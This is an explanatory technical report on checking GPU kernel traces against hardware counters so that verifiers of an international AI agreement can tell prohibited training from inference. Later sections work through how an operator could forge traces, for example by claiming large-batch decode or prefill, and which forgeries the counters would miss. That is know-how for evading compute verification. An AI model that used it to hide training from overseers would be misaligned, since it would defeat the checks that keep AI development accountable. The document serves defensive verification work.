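# Cross-checking software traces against GPU hardware performance counters

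## Kernel traces, hardware counters and who reads them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many calculations in parallel, and most large AI models run on clusters of these chips. There are two ways to find out what a GPU has done. Software on the host computer can write a *kernel trace*, a list of the programs ("kernels") that the GPU ran, with each one's start and end times. The chip also contains *hardware counters*, circuits that count events or busy cycles regardless of which program is running. Cross-checking the two means calculating the counter readings that the trace implies and comparing them with the actual readings.

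Engineers compare software traces with hardware counters to find wasted computing time. When the supplier of a trace has a reason to lie, the same comparison can be used to test whether the trace is true. Suppose a state has promised not to train AI models above a certain size but may go on using the models it has. A verifier, the outside party that checks the promise, asks what 10,000 GPUs did last month. The operator who runs them hands over a trace in which every kernel belongs to *inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests, and none to *training*, which creates or changes a model by adjusting its numerical weights. The trace was written by the operator's own software and could have been falsified, so the verifier checks it against the GPUs' counters.

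### Why an agreement needs the distinction

Training and inference run on the same chips, so counting chips cannot distinguish them. Yet some proposed rules treat the two very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic additions and multiplications that make up AI computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, but people could keep using current AI systems. Under this treaty, anyone monitoring chips would first have to distinguish inference on existing models from training of new ones.

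*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic for the H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and a healthy range for training of 35–50% of that peak. At 40% of peak, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours. The 10,000 GPUs in the example would finish it in about three days, a tenth of their month, and would reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes. A verifier who accepts a false label on a tenth of the chip-hours has therefore missed a prohibited run.

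Labels matter this much because most verification schemes work by accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared (self-reported) uses of computing power comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the same approach in terms of chip-hours. A data centre keeps a registry of its workloads, lets others verify the entries, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A kernel trace is in effect a very detailed registry entry, and a false entry invalidates the total of verified chip-hours.

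Scher and Thiergart suggest that high-level measures of a chip, such as its power draw, bandwidth and core utilization, could serve as a secondary check on the registry, which is the role counters would play. But they are wary of the idea because many such measures look easy to spoof for an adversary with the resources of a state. For example, the adversary could accept training that runs 20% slower to make it look like inference. They think the method could become robust if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The inspectors would measure the chips while confirming that the work was inference, and keep those measurements as a baseline.

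Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger, and they expect substantial danger to come from inference and from further training of finished models. Reliably telling training from inference would enforce a rule about training, but no measurement can ensure that the rule captures the risk.

### The tenant, the operator and the verifier

Who could have forged the trace depends on which software each party controls. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) consider two kinds of evader in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

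A cloud tenant, a customer who rents GPU time, controls the programs that run on the rented GPUs but not the host's operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers). If a tenant hands over a false trace, the cloud company can check it against counters that the company reads through software the tenant cannot tamper with. A tenant may also split one training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Detecting this depends on each company correctly classifying the work on its own machines.

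The other evader is the operator. An operator who owns the GPUs controls the whole software stack, including the *read path*, which is the chain of firmware, driver and software that carries a counter value to the verifier. The operator then supplies both the trace and the counter readings, so agreement between them proves little unless something protects the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results for this case depend on a hardware mechanism that stops the operator from disabling the readings, altering them or injecting false ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) instead assumes that the operator keeps full control of the GPU and the verifier owns a probe that measures current on the GPU's power supply.

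Baker and colleagues take the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security. The Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier can be a government body or a third party. In an international agreement, the operator will usually be on the Prover's side, perhaps with state backing, so the harder of the two cases applies.

### What a kernel trace holds

An AI workload reaches the GPU as a long series of kernels. One might multiply two matrices and the next might add two lists of numbers. On NVIDIA hardware, a library called CUPTI produces an activity record for each kernel execution. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityKernel9* documents the record's contents, which include the kernel's name, its start and end times in nanoseconds, and the IDs of the GPU and stream (the queue of work) it ran on.

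The trace also includes each kernel's launch settings. A kernel runs as many parallel threads, which the programmer groups into blocks, and the blocks into a grid. The GPU distributes the blocks over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are its repeated compute units. The SXM version of the H100 has 132 of them. The launch settings include the dimensions of the grid and of each block, the number of registers each thread needs, and the amount of shared memory the kernel reserves. Readers can use these to work out how many SMs a kernel could have filled and how many of its threads could reside on an SM at once.

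The record has no field for the arithmetic that the kernel performed or the bytes that it moved. Getting from "this kernel ran for 80 microseconds" to a number of operations requires outside knowledge of what the named kernel does and of the matrices it worked on. The name is just a string of text, and the code behind it doesn't have to do what the name suggests.

Developers rarely call CUPTI directly. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, has a profiler called *torch.profiler* (2020) that uses CUPTI to trace kernels and exports the result as a plain-text JSON file. AMD's *PyTorch traces in TraceLens* explains that each entry in such a file is an event with a start time, a duration, and process and thread numbers. The events include kernels and copies of data between the main processor and the GPU. Other frameworks have equivalents, such as OpenXLA's *GPU Kernel Stats Tool* for the XLA compiler,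 which lists kernel names, registers, shared memory, and block and grid dimensions.

The PyTorch profiler lets users choose which steps of a job to record, turn the recording of GPU activity off and on partway through, and add their own metadata to the file. These options are useful because someone debugging a month-long job doesn't want a record of every step. But even a trace that nobody has altered may cover only part of the job, so a gap in the file isn't evidence that the GPU was idle. The file is also text, so forging an entry takes no special equipment.

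The list of kernels also lacks a reliable statement of what the work was for. The benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) pairs each trace with a "workload card" that declares the model architecture, phase of work, batch size and sequence length. Its software uses the card to estimate how much useful computation took place. That is reasonable when participants cooperate, but in a compliance dispute the operator might misstate the phase of work.

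### What the hardware counters measure

Each SM contains general-purpose arithmetic units and *tensor cores*, which multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the tensor cores in one H100 SM perform 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, while its general-purpose units perform 256 32-bit operations. Modern AI consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so the tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in training and inference.

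The tensor core counter measures the fraction of cycles in a collection window during which the tensor cores were active. The GPU accumulates active and total cycles throughout the window, so the active count includes short bursts of activity between readings.

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) software collects such counters across a cluster. The *Profiling* chapter of NVIDIA's documentation defines the available fields. Six kinds of reading matter most for checking a trace.

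| Reading | Definition |
|---|---|
| SM activity | Fraction of time in which an SM had at least one active warp (a group of 32 threads that execute together), averaged over all SMs. A warp that is waiting for memory counts as active. |
| Occupancy | Warps resident on an SM as a fraction of the most it can hold. |
| Tensor activity | Fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores were busy. |
| DRAM activity | Fraction of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's main memory. About 0.8 is the highest value achievable in practice. |
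| NVLink bytes | Bytes per second sent and received over NVIDIA's direct links between GPUs, without protocol headers. |
| PCIe bytes | Bytes per second sent and received over the bus that connects the GPU to its host, with protocol headers. |

Each of these counters is an average over an interval, one second by default, and covers the whole device. NVIDIA describes them as "interval averages, not a kernel trace". They don't identify individual kernels, and thousands of kernels can run in a second. A tensor activity of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of the SMs ran at full capacity for the whole second, that all of them ran at a fifth of their capacity, or that all of them ran at full capacity for 200 milliseconds and then stopped. SM activity can narrow this down. If it was also 0.2, the SMs cannot all have been active for the whole second.

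In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a test program runs a steady matrix-multiplication load on an A100, the generation before the H100. Once the load is running, the compute engine is active about 97% of the time, tensor activity is about 0.93, and DRAM activity is 0.000. Someone with only those three readings could conclude that the chip was multiplying matrices at close to its full rate, on data that hardly ever left the chip, but could not tell which program was running or why.

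Despite this lack of detail, tensor activity is useful to a verifier because it covers all tensor-core work in the interval, including kernels that the operator left out of the trace. Deleting a line from the JSON file does not reduce the measured activity.

Developer profilers such as NVIDIA's Nsight Compute attach counter readings to individual kernels, which would make the comparison with a trace far more direct. But Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time of one monitoring proposal that relies on Nsight Compute at 1,200–5,300%, too much for a data centre to run continuously. DCGM's averaged readings require no change to the application and add little overhead, so anyone who wants to monitor thousands of GPUs for months has to work with them.

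### The coarser NVML signals

Much of the research on detecting training instead uses readings from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. These signals are available on every NVIDIA GPU from the Pascal generation onwards.

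GPU utilization is a much weaker measure than the SM activity its name suggests. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of a sample period, between a sixth of a second and one second long, during which one or more kernels were executing. If a single block occupied one SM of an H100 for the whole period, GPU utilization would be 100%, but SM activity would be 1/132, or under 1%. None of the nine signals counts tensor-core cycles, so they reflect matrix multiplication only indirectly, mostly through power.

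The two libraries overlap. Since October 2022, NVML has had an interface called GPM, which reports counter-based figures for SMs, tensor cores, PCIe and NVLink on GPUs from the H100's generation (Hopper) onwards. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) compared four weeks of readings from 52 machines, each with four H100s, against power consumption. The traditional GPU utilization figure had a correlation of 0.79 with power, compared with 0.86 for its counter-based version and 0.95 for SM utilization. The counters therefore seem to follow physical work more closely than the traditional figure does, but correlation with power does not show whether they can separate training from inference.

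### Training and inference on the hardware

Each training step has three stages. In the *forward pass*, the GPU runs a batch of examples through the model's layers and compares the output with the desired output. In the *backward pass*, it works back through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight, which is how much and in which direction changing that weight would change the error. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires roughly two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's weights and one for the gradient passed to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore needs about twice as much arithmetic, a ratio that Rahman and Tajdari treat as a basic physical constraint on anyone trying to hide training. Finally, the *optimizer update* changes the weights, which takes little matrix multiplication but many memory reads and writes.

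GPUs that share a training run have to exchange data. In the most common arrangement, each GPU processes different examples and the GPUs combine their gradients at every step. This produces regular traffic over NVLink within a machine and over the network between machines.

Language model inference has two phases and no backward pass. During *prefill*, the model processes all the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the user's prompt in parallel, using large matrices that keep the tensor cores busy. During *decode*, the model generates its answer one token at a time. The GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, and it does little arithmetic per byte read. Operators increase the arithmetic per byte by decoding for many users at once, so that they share each read of the weights, but memory traffic remains the bottleneck at ordinary batch sizes.

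These differences determine how much an operator can conceal with a trace. If the trace consists mostly of decode kernels, the counters should show high DRAM activity and low tensor activity, so weeks of high tensor activity would contradict it. Training is easier to conceal with a trace that consists mainly of prefill, because prefill is essentially a forward pass and its tensor activity could also come from a training run.

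## What a claimed trace predicts for each counter

A claimed trace lists kernels and their durations, while the counters report fractions of cycles and bytes per second. To compare them, a verifier estimates how many operations and bytes the listed kernels needed and divides by what the GPU could have handled in the same time. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but the prediction is less certain when a cache, a software library or a changing clock speed affects how a kernel's work shows up in the counter readings.

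### Tensor activity

Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix produces M × N numbers. Each of them takes K multiplications and K additions, so the whole job takes 2MNK operations. At 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle for each of its 132 SMs, an H100 can perform 540,672 per cycle. The verifier adds up 2MNK over all the matrix multiplications claimed for an interval and divides:

tensor activity = sum of 2MNK ÷ (540,672 × elapsed cycles)

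Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, takes 8.8 trillion operations, which would occupy all the tensor cores for 16.3 million cycles. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz during a sustained multiplication of this size on an H100. If the trace lists the kernel's duration as 13 milliseconds, the kernel would span 17.6 million cycles at that speed, and the tensor cores should have been busy for 93% of them.

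The verifier has to take M, N and K from a declaration of the model and batch size, such as a *CCL-Bench 1.0* workload card. A layer's weight matrix fixes K and N, and the number of tokens that the GPU processes together fixes M. The prediction therefore depends partly on what the operator declares, but the GPU's top speed limits what the operator can claim. At the tensor cores' maximum clock of 1,830 MHz, the multiplication above takes at least 8.9 milliseconds, so a trace that shows it finishing in 7 milliseconds is false whatever the counters read. Sustained rates close to the peak are also suspicious. In a benchmark guide for the GH200, which has a GPU of the H100's generation, NVIDIA (2024) reports 813 trillion operations per second, or 82% of the peak, for a large BF16 multiplication that it chose for speed.

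The formula needs a correction because the hardware performs more than 2MNK operations. GPU libraries divide the result matrix into rectangular tiles and compute every tile in full, filling any part that extends past the matrix's edge with zeros. Multiplying zeros keeps the tensor cores as busy as multiplying real data, so the verifier should round each dimension up to a whole number of tiles. If the tiles are 160 columns wide, a matrix with 4,096 columns needs 26 of them, and the GPU does the work of 4,160 columns. Some kernels also group tiles into clusters and round up again to a whole cluster.

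The names of kernels in NVIDIA's nvJet family include their tile and cluster sizes. Pedersen and colleagues used these sizes to predict the number of operations, and in every test came within 1,000 of the profiler's count. Other families' names don't contain enough information, so an exact prediction requires running the kernel. Padding adds only a few percent to the operation count of large multiplications but can add more than half to that of small ones, which will matter for decode.

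The number format changes the calculation too. H100 tensor cores work twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, as in BF16, so an operator who claims FP8 can account for the same tensor activity with twice as many operations. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate tensor activity fields for FP16/BF16, INT8, FP8 and other formats on GPUs that support them, and a verifier could use these to detect a false claim about the format. A mismatch doesn't prove that the operator lied, because NVIDIA's cuBLAS library sometimes runs operations in one format on the hardware for another. When a trace mixes formats, the verifier should convert each kernel's operations to cycles at the rate for its format, then add up the cycles.

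Leaving out the general-purpose units makes the prediction only slightly less accurate for an ordinary workload. Pedersen and colleagues cite a finding that matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a layer of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models.

### From tensor activity to OFU

Tensor activity is a share of cycles, but MFU (model FLOPs utilization), the usual measure of training efficiency, compares rates per second. The clock speed connects them. In one second the chip performs

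operations per second = tensor activity × 540,672 × clock speed

and its peak rate is the same product at full activity and maximum clock speed:

132 × 4,096 × 1,830 MHz = 989 trillion operations per second

When the first expression is divided by the second, the number of operations per cycle cancels out. What remains is overall FLOP utilization (OFU), which Pedersen and colleagues propose as an estimate of MFU:

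OFU = tensor activity × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

In the example above, 0.93 × 1,352 ÷ 1,830 gives an OFU of 0.68. Calculated directly, 8.8 trillion operations in 13 milliseconds is 677 trillion per second, which is also 68% of the peak. The number format also cancels out, so a verifier can calculate OFU without knowing anything about the model.

The maximum clock speed has to be that of the tensor cores. An H100's SMs can run at up to 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in BF16 and other low-precision formats. Using 1,980 MHz would give a peak of 1,070 trillion operations per second, which is 8% too high.

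Idle time causes a less obvious problem. Wassermann and colleagues found that several of the H100's readings are fractions of cycles, not of time, and an idle GPU lowers its clock, to 345 MHz in one of their examples. If a GPU works at 1,800 MHz for half a second and idles at 345 MHz for the other half, 84% of the second's cycles fall in the working half. A verifier who only added up kernel durations would expect at most 50% activity and might accuse an honest operator of hiding work.

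Multiplying by the clock speed fixes this if the clock speed is the true average over the same interval. Here the average is about 1,072 MHz, and 84% of that is 900 MHz, half the working speed. But DCGM reports the clock speed at a single instant, so the verifier has to average many readings. Those readings also can't be too far apart, because DCGM averages the tensor counter over 30 seconds at most.

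### DRAM activity

NVIDIA gives the H100's main memory a peak rate of 3,352 GB/s. At the memory's clock speed of 2,619 MHz, this is 1,280 bytes per cycle. If every active cycle carries a full load, the prediction is

DRAM activity = bytes moved ÷ (3,352 GB/s × elapsed seconds)

Bytes are harder to work out than operations. A matrix multiplication has to read both inputs and write its result at least once, so in BF16 it moves at least 2 × (MK + KN + MN) bytes. For the 16,384-wide example, that minimum is 1.6 GB, which over 13 milliseconds gives a DRAM activity of under 0.04. The kernel can read more than the minimum because each tile of the result needs long strips of both inputs, and many tiles need the same strips. With 256 × 160 tiles and no cache, it would read 89 GB, about twice what the memory could deliver in that time.

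The actual figure depends on how much of the data stays in the chip's caches. In *Nsight Compute on Hopper*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user profiled a matrix multiplication that loaded a large amount of data at cache level, but the profiler reported far less traffic to main memory (DRAM), and sometimes none. For large multiplications, the claimed trace therefore gives a firm minimum for DRAM activity but only a loose maximum. The prediction is much tighter for decode, because the model's weights are far too large for the cache and the GPU has to fetch nearly all of them from DRAM at every step.

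The highest possible reading is also uncertain. NVIDIA gives a practical maximum of about 0.8 for DCGM's field, which corresponds to 2.7 TB/s on an H100. But when NVIDIA ran STREAM, a standard test of memory speed, the H100s moved 3.06 to 3.13 TB/s, or 91–93% of the peak. Either the reading on an H100 can exceed 0.8, or an active cycle doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bytes. A verifier could settle this by running a memory test at a known rate and recording the reading. The example below uses 2.7 TB/s and then checks whether the higher figure would change the result.

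### A training run disguised as decode

Suppose an operator trains a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) in BF16. The model is *dense*, meaning every token passes through all its weights. The training runs on H100 GPUs, each performing 396 trillion operations per second, which is 40% of peak.

In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, so training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, or 48 billion per token for this model. Each GPU processes about 8,200 tokens per second. For simplicity, we assume the clock stays at 1,830 MHz, so tensor activity and OFU are both 0.40. At a lower clock speed, tensor activity would be higher, but OFU would still be 0.40.

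The operator hands over a forged trace in which each GPU runs decode for 32 users at once (a *batch* of 32). At each step, the GPU reads all the weights, which take up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. This takes about 6 milliseconds at 2.7 TB/s, so the GPU completes about 168 steps and generates about 5,400 new tokens per second. Decode needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so the GPU performs 86 trillion operations per second, 9% of its peak.

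The forged trace predicts tensor activity of about 0.09 and DRAM activity near the maximum of 0.8, but the tensor counter shows 0.40. Using the memory speed from the STREAM test raises the predicted tensor activity only to 0.10. OFU is off by at most a few percentage points in controlled tests, so a gap of 30 points isn't noise.

A better-informed forger would pick a batch size that matches the tensor counter. At each step the GPU reads 2 bytes per parameter and performs 2 operations per parameter for each user in the batch. Decode therefore performs as many operations per byte as there are users. An H100 at full speed can do about 369 operations in the time it takes to read one byte at 2.7 TB/s, so

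tensor activity in decode = batch size ÷ 369

as long as memory speed is the bottleneck. A batch of 148 gives 0.40. (With the STREAM figure, the matching batch would be about 128.) The GPU still has to read the weights as fast as it can, however, so the predicted DRAM activity stays near 0.8.

| Workload on each GPU | Tokens per second | Tensor activity | DRAM activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: training at 40% of peak | 8,200 | 0.40 | roughly 0.1, probably higher in practice |
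| Claimed: decode, batch of 32 | 5,400 | 0.09 | near 0.8 |
| Claimed: decode, batch of 148 | 24,800 | 0.40 | near 0.8 |

The 0.1 for training is a rough estimate. To reach 0.8, the run would have to move about 325 MB per token. Training reads the weights for thousands of tokens at a time, so if each GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step, traffic for weights, gradients and the optimizer totals less than 10 MB per token.

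Most of the rest is intermediate results. A typical model of this size has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token between them, so reading or writing one such set in every layer moves 0.26 MB. Kernels do this perhaps 120 times in the forward and backward passes, which adds about 30 MB per token. Rereading data that has dropped out of the cache will increase the total, but even three times this estimate would be far below what the decode claim predicts.

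Padding makes the tensor counter less decisive in the first case than the table suggests. If the decode kernels use tiles 128 rows high, a batch of 32 fills only a quarter of each tile. The tensor cores then do four times as much work as the batch needs, and the predicted activity rises from 0.09 to 0.35, which is close to 0.40. The operator could have chosen inefficient kernels, or could claim afterwards to have done so. The mismatch in DRAM activity remains, because padding happens inside the chip and moves no extra weights from main memory.

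### Attention and cached keys and values

The example so far includes only multiplications by the model's weights and leaves out *attention*, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds operations for each token in proportion to the length of the text. In training on sequences of 8,192 tokens, it would add about 13% to this model's arithmetic, and the GPU would process about 7,300 tokens per second instead of 8,200 at the same tensor activity.

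Many training runs save memory through recomputation. They discard intermediate results and repeat the forward pass when the backward pass needs them, which raises the number of operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8. A complete kernel trace lists the repeated kernels, so a sum over kernels includes the extra operations, while the shortcut of 6 operations omits them.

For decode, the more serious omission is memory traffic. The model stores numbers called *keys* and *values* for every token of each conversation and reads them back whenever it generates another token. Their size depends on the model's design. A common design for a model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each key or value has 128 numbers, so the total is 131 kB per token in BF16.

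With 2,000 tokens in each of 32 conversations, the cached keys and values occupy 8.4 GB. The GPU has to read them at every step along with the 16 GB of weights, so each step takes about 50% longer. The predicted tensor activity falls from 0.09 to about 0.06, while DRAM activity stays at its maximum. Including the cache widens the gap between the forged trace's prediction and the actual reading.

Reading keys and values also undermines the claim of a batch of 148. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, the GPU would have to read 39 GB of keys and values at every step, and tensor activity would be about 0.12, not 0.40. If conversations average more than roughly 830 tokens, decode cannot reach 0.40 at any batch size, because reading each user's keys and values takes longer than the arithmetic for that user's next token.

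A forger might also try to match both counters with a huge batch. With a batch of about 1,200, the GPU would read the weights so seldom that those reads alone would produce about the same low DRAM activity as training. But to match a tensor activity of 0.40, the GPU would have to generate about 24,700 tokens per second. At a DRAM activity of 0.1, it could then move only around 13 MB of data per token, which would hold the keys and values of at most about 100 earlier tokens, even if reading the weights used no traffic. If training moves three times as much data as estimated, the limit rises to about 300 tokens. A service whose conversations are all that short is possible but unusual, and the verifier could ask for evidence of it.

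This reasoning rules out decode but not prefill, which resembles training in both readings.

### Reads and writes

The ratio of memory reads to writes can also distinguish the workloads. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. In a typical set-up, it reads 16 bytes per weight (a 32-bit copy of the weight, both averages and the gradient) and writes 14 bytes (the new weight, the new averages and a BF16 copy of the weight), so reads and writes are nearly equal.

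Memory traffic during decode is almost all reads. With a batch of 32, the GPU reads 16 GB of weights per step and writes only about 4 MB of new keys and values. It also writes intermediate results, but even if they all went to main memory, the GPU would still read around 100 bytes for every byte it wrote.

The optimizer update is so short that it hardly shows in a reading averaged over one second. When eight GPUs share the work, each updates 1 billion weights and moves 30 GB, which takes about 11 milliseconds of a two-second step. The read-to-write ratio would still be informative, because the forward pass of training writes intermediate results that the backward pass reads. A whole training step should read perhaps two bytes for each byte it writes, which is far from the ratio for decode.

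DCGM can't supply this ratio, however, because its DRAM field merges the two directions. NVML's counter-based interface also offers only a single figure for memory utilization. Two of NVIDIA's developer tools do separate the directions:

- Nsight Systems shows a program's activity on a timeline. NVIDIA's *User Guide* for it lists separate read and write bandwidths for several chip families. In the forum thread *How to measure the number of HBM bytes read/written for a kernel?*, a user who is working on an H100 quotes the tool's read metric, a percentage of peak throughput.
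- Nsight Compute has one counter for bytes read and another for bytes written. A reply in *Measuring peak read/write bandwidth across device memory* gives the command for collecting both. According to the H100 thread, the tool reports bytes only when it profiles a particular kernel or range of code, not when it takes periodic samples.

Neither tool can replace continuous monitoring. Nsight Compute slows programs down too much. Nsight Systems can sample thousands of times per second, fast enough to catch an 11-millisecond optimizer update, but NVIDIA warns that only one tool at a time can use these counters. DCGM would therefore have to pause, and it reports blank values while paused. A verifier could instead measure the ratio in short sessions. These would have to be unannounced, because an operator who knew the schedule could run real inference during them.

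### NVLink bytes

Even a model of this size usually has to be trained on several GPUs. The BF16 weights and gradients and Adam's 32-bit data take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. The usual solution is to *shard* the model, so that each of eight GPUs keeps an eighth of this data throughout the run and fetches the rest when needed.

The borrowing produces a predictable amount of traffic. Before a forward pass, each GPU needs all 16 GB of weights but has only 2 GB of them. In the simplest method the GPUs form a ring. Each passes 2 GB to its neighbour, then passes on the 2 GB it has just received, and after seven rounds every GPU has the full set. It has sent 14 GB and received 14 GB. In general, collecting S bytes across n GPUs requires each to send

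bytes sent = S × (n − 1) ÷ n

The GPUs usually discard the borrowed weights after use and collect them again for the backward pass. They then add up their gradients, and each keeps the eighth it is responsible for. This transfers another 14 GB if the gradients are in BF16. In total, each GPU sends 42 GB and receives 42 GB per step. With 16,384 tokens per GPU and about two seconds per step, DCGM should show an average of 21 GB/s in each direction. The amount of data per step doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so a step with a quarter of the tokens would quadruple the rate.

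The forged decode trace predicts NVLink counters close to zero. The model's 16 GB of weights fit on one GPU, so eight GPUs that serve users separately don't need to exchange data.

The operator might instead claim that the eight GPUs serve one copy of the model together, each holding a slice of every layer. The GPUs would then have to combine their partial results twice per layer, which for the 32-layer model means each GPU sends about 0.9 MB per token. To explain a tensor activity of 0.40 on all eight GPUs, the group would have to generate about 198,000 tokens per second, and each GPU would send 182 GB/s. The NVLink counters show 21 GB/s. Claiming only about 23,000 tokens per second would match the NVLink reading, but tensor activity would then have to be under 0.05. The two readings together therefore restrict the claim far more than either does alone.

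These predictions require knowing how the GPUs exchange data, because in some systems the switch between the GPUs copies or adds data itself, which reduces the bytes that each GPU sends. The communication kernels in the trace and the declared settings must be detailed enough for the verifier to calculate the traffic volume. *CCL-Bench 1.0* shows that this is practical when contributors are honest. Its software calculated traffic volumes from stored traces to explain why one training set-up was slower than another.

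DCGM excludes protocol headers from its NVLink readings, so the verifier can compare those readings directly with the calculated volume. Nsight Systems counts user data and protocol data separately, but NVIDIA notes that it may show inactive links as fully utilized.

### SM activity and occupancy

The predictions so far depend on what the claimed kernels computed, but those for SM activity and occupancy depend on how the program launched the kernels, which the trace records directly.

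SM activity follows from the number of blocks in the grid. A kernel with 66 blocks can occupy at most half of an H100's 132 SMs. If a kernel has 200 blocks and each SM can hold only one at a time, 132 run first and the remaining 68 follow. Assuming all blocks take equally long, the average SM activity is 200 ÷ 264, or about 0.76.

Occupancy also depends on how many blocks fit on an SM. An H100 SM can hold 64 warps and has 65,536 registers and 228 kB of shared memory. The verifier calculates how many blocks each limit allows and takes the smallest. Suppose a matrix multiplication kernel uses blocks of 384 threads, with 168 registers per thread and 200 kB of shared memory per block. The warp limit allows five blocks, but registers and shared memory each allow only one. That block has 12 warps, so the occupancy is 12 ÷ 64, or 0.19. A kernel that adds two lists of numbers, with 256 threads per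 block and 32 registers per thread, can reach all 64 warps.

To predict a reading, the verifier weights each kernel's occupancy by its share of the interval. If the trace shows the multiplication kernel running for 70% of the time and the addition kernel for 20%, with the GPU idle for the rest, the average is 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 1.0, or about 0.33. This is an upper limit because it uses the *theoretical* occupancy that the launch settings allow. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* distinguishes this from the *achieved* occupancy, which is lower when there are too few blocks or some of them finish early.

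Idle time distorts readings of SM utilization and occupancy in the same way it distorts readings of tensor activity. Wassermann and colleagues compared NVML's readings for both metrics with Nsight Compute's on several scientific programs. The raw values differed on average by 28 percentage points for SM utilization and 9 for occupancy. Correcting for clock speed reduced the differences to about 2 and 1, so a verifier who skipped the correction could easily reject a true trace.

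On older GPUs, the readings may not come from the same moments. A V100 can't measure SM activity and tensor activity together, so DCGM alternates between them and estimates each from samples. NVIDIA warns that this produces zeros when the software collects readings too often, so a zero from such a GPU doesn't prove that it was idle.

Even an accurate occupancy reading is weak evidence of what the work was for. Many mixtures of kernels average 0.33, and training and prefill can use the same multiplication kernels with the same launch settings. Occupancy is more useful for catching a careless forgery. An operator who replaces the training kernels in a trace with decode kernels must also supply new launch settings, and those settings imply an occupancy that the actual kernels may not have had.

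## False traces that the counters would not expose

A large mismatch between a claimed trace and the counters shows that the trace is wrong somewhere. A match is much weaker evidence, because many different traces are consistent with the same readings. Those traces include both inference and training, so a verifier could mistake one for the other.

### Thousands of kernels, eight readings

Suppose a trace lists 5,000 kernels that ran on one GPU in one second. The six kinds of reading described earlier give the verifier eight numbers for that second, because NVLink and PCIe each have one for sending and one for receiving. Each number is a total or an average over all 5,000 kernels. Watching for longer doesn't improve the ratio of readings to kernels, because every extra second adds eight more readings and another few thousand kernels.

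The eight readings constrain the trace only loosely. DCGM's command-line tool prints activity readings to three decimal places, so each has about 1,000 possible values, or 10 bits of information. Even with exact byte counts, the eight readings together hold roughly 200 bits. If each of the 5,000 kernels could be one of just two kinds, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible traces, and on average about 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ of them would share each set of readings.

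Most of the differences between these traces are harmless. Reordering the kernels within a second leaves every average unchanged, and no agreement is likely to restrict their order. The same is true of the timing of traffic between GPUs. In an example from NVIDIA, 1 GB sent during one second reads as 1 GB/s whether it flowed steadily or in bursts. The differences matter to a verifier only when two traces fit the readings but differ in something the agreement restricts, such as the amount of training.

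### Claiming prefill

The 8-billion-parameter training run in the decode example has a tensor activity of 0.40 and processes about 8,200 tokens per second on each GPU. Training takes 48 billion operations per token, while prefill takes only 16 billion because it needs just the forward pass. A forged trace that claims prefill at about 24,700 tokens per second on each GPU would therefore imply the same tensor activity as the training run.

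The predicted memory traffic is also similar. If prefill processes 16,384 tokens at a time, reading the weights adds about 1 MB per token. If the forward pass accounts for a third of the intermediate results that training reads and writes, those add another 10 MB per token. At 24,700 tokens per second, DRAM activity would be about 0.08, compared with roughly 0.1 for training. Both figures are rough, and caching could change either by more than their difference.

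| | Actual: training | Claimed: prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second on each GPU | 8,200 | 24,700 |
| Operations per token | 48 billion | 16 billion |
| Tensor activity | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DRAM activity | roughly 0.1 | roughly 0.08 |
| NVLink, each direction | 21 GB/s | 0 to 182 GB/s, depending on how the GPUs share the model |

The NVLink reading contradicts the simplest version of the claim, in which each GPU does prefill separately and exchanges almost nothing. But some ways of dividing a model among GPUs produce traffic between that level and the 182 GB/s of eight GPUs sharing one copy, so 21 GB/s could still come from inference. The verifier should therefore get the operator to declare the arrangement before anyone looks at the readings, because an explanation given afterwards is much weaker evidence.

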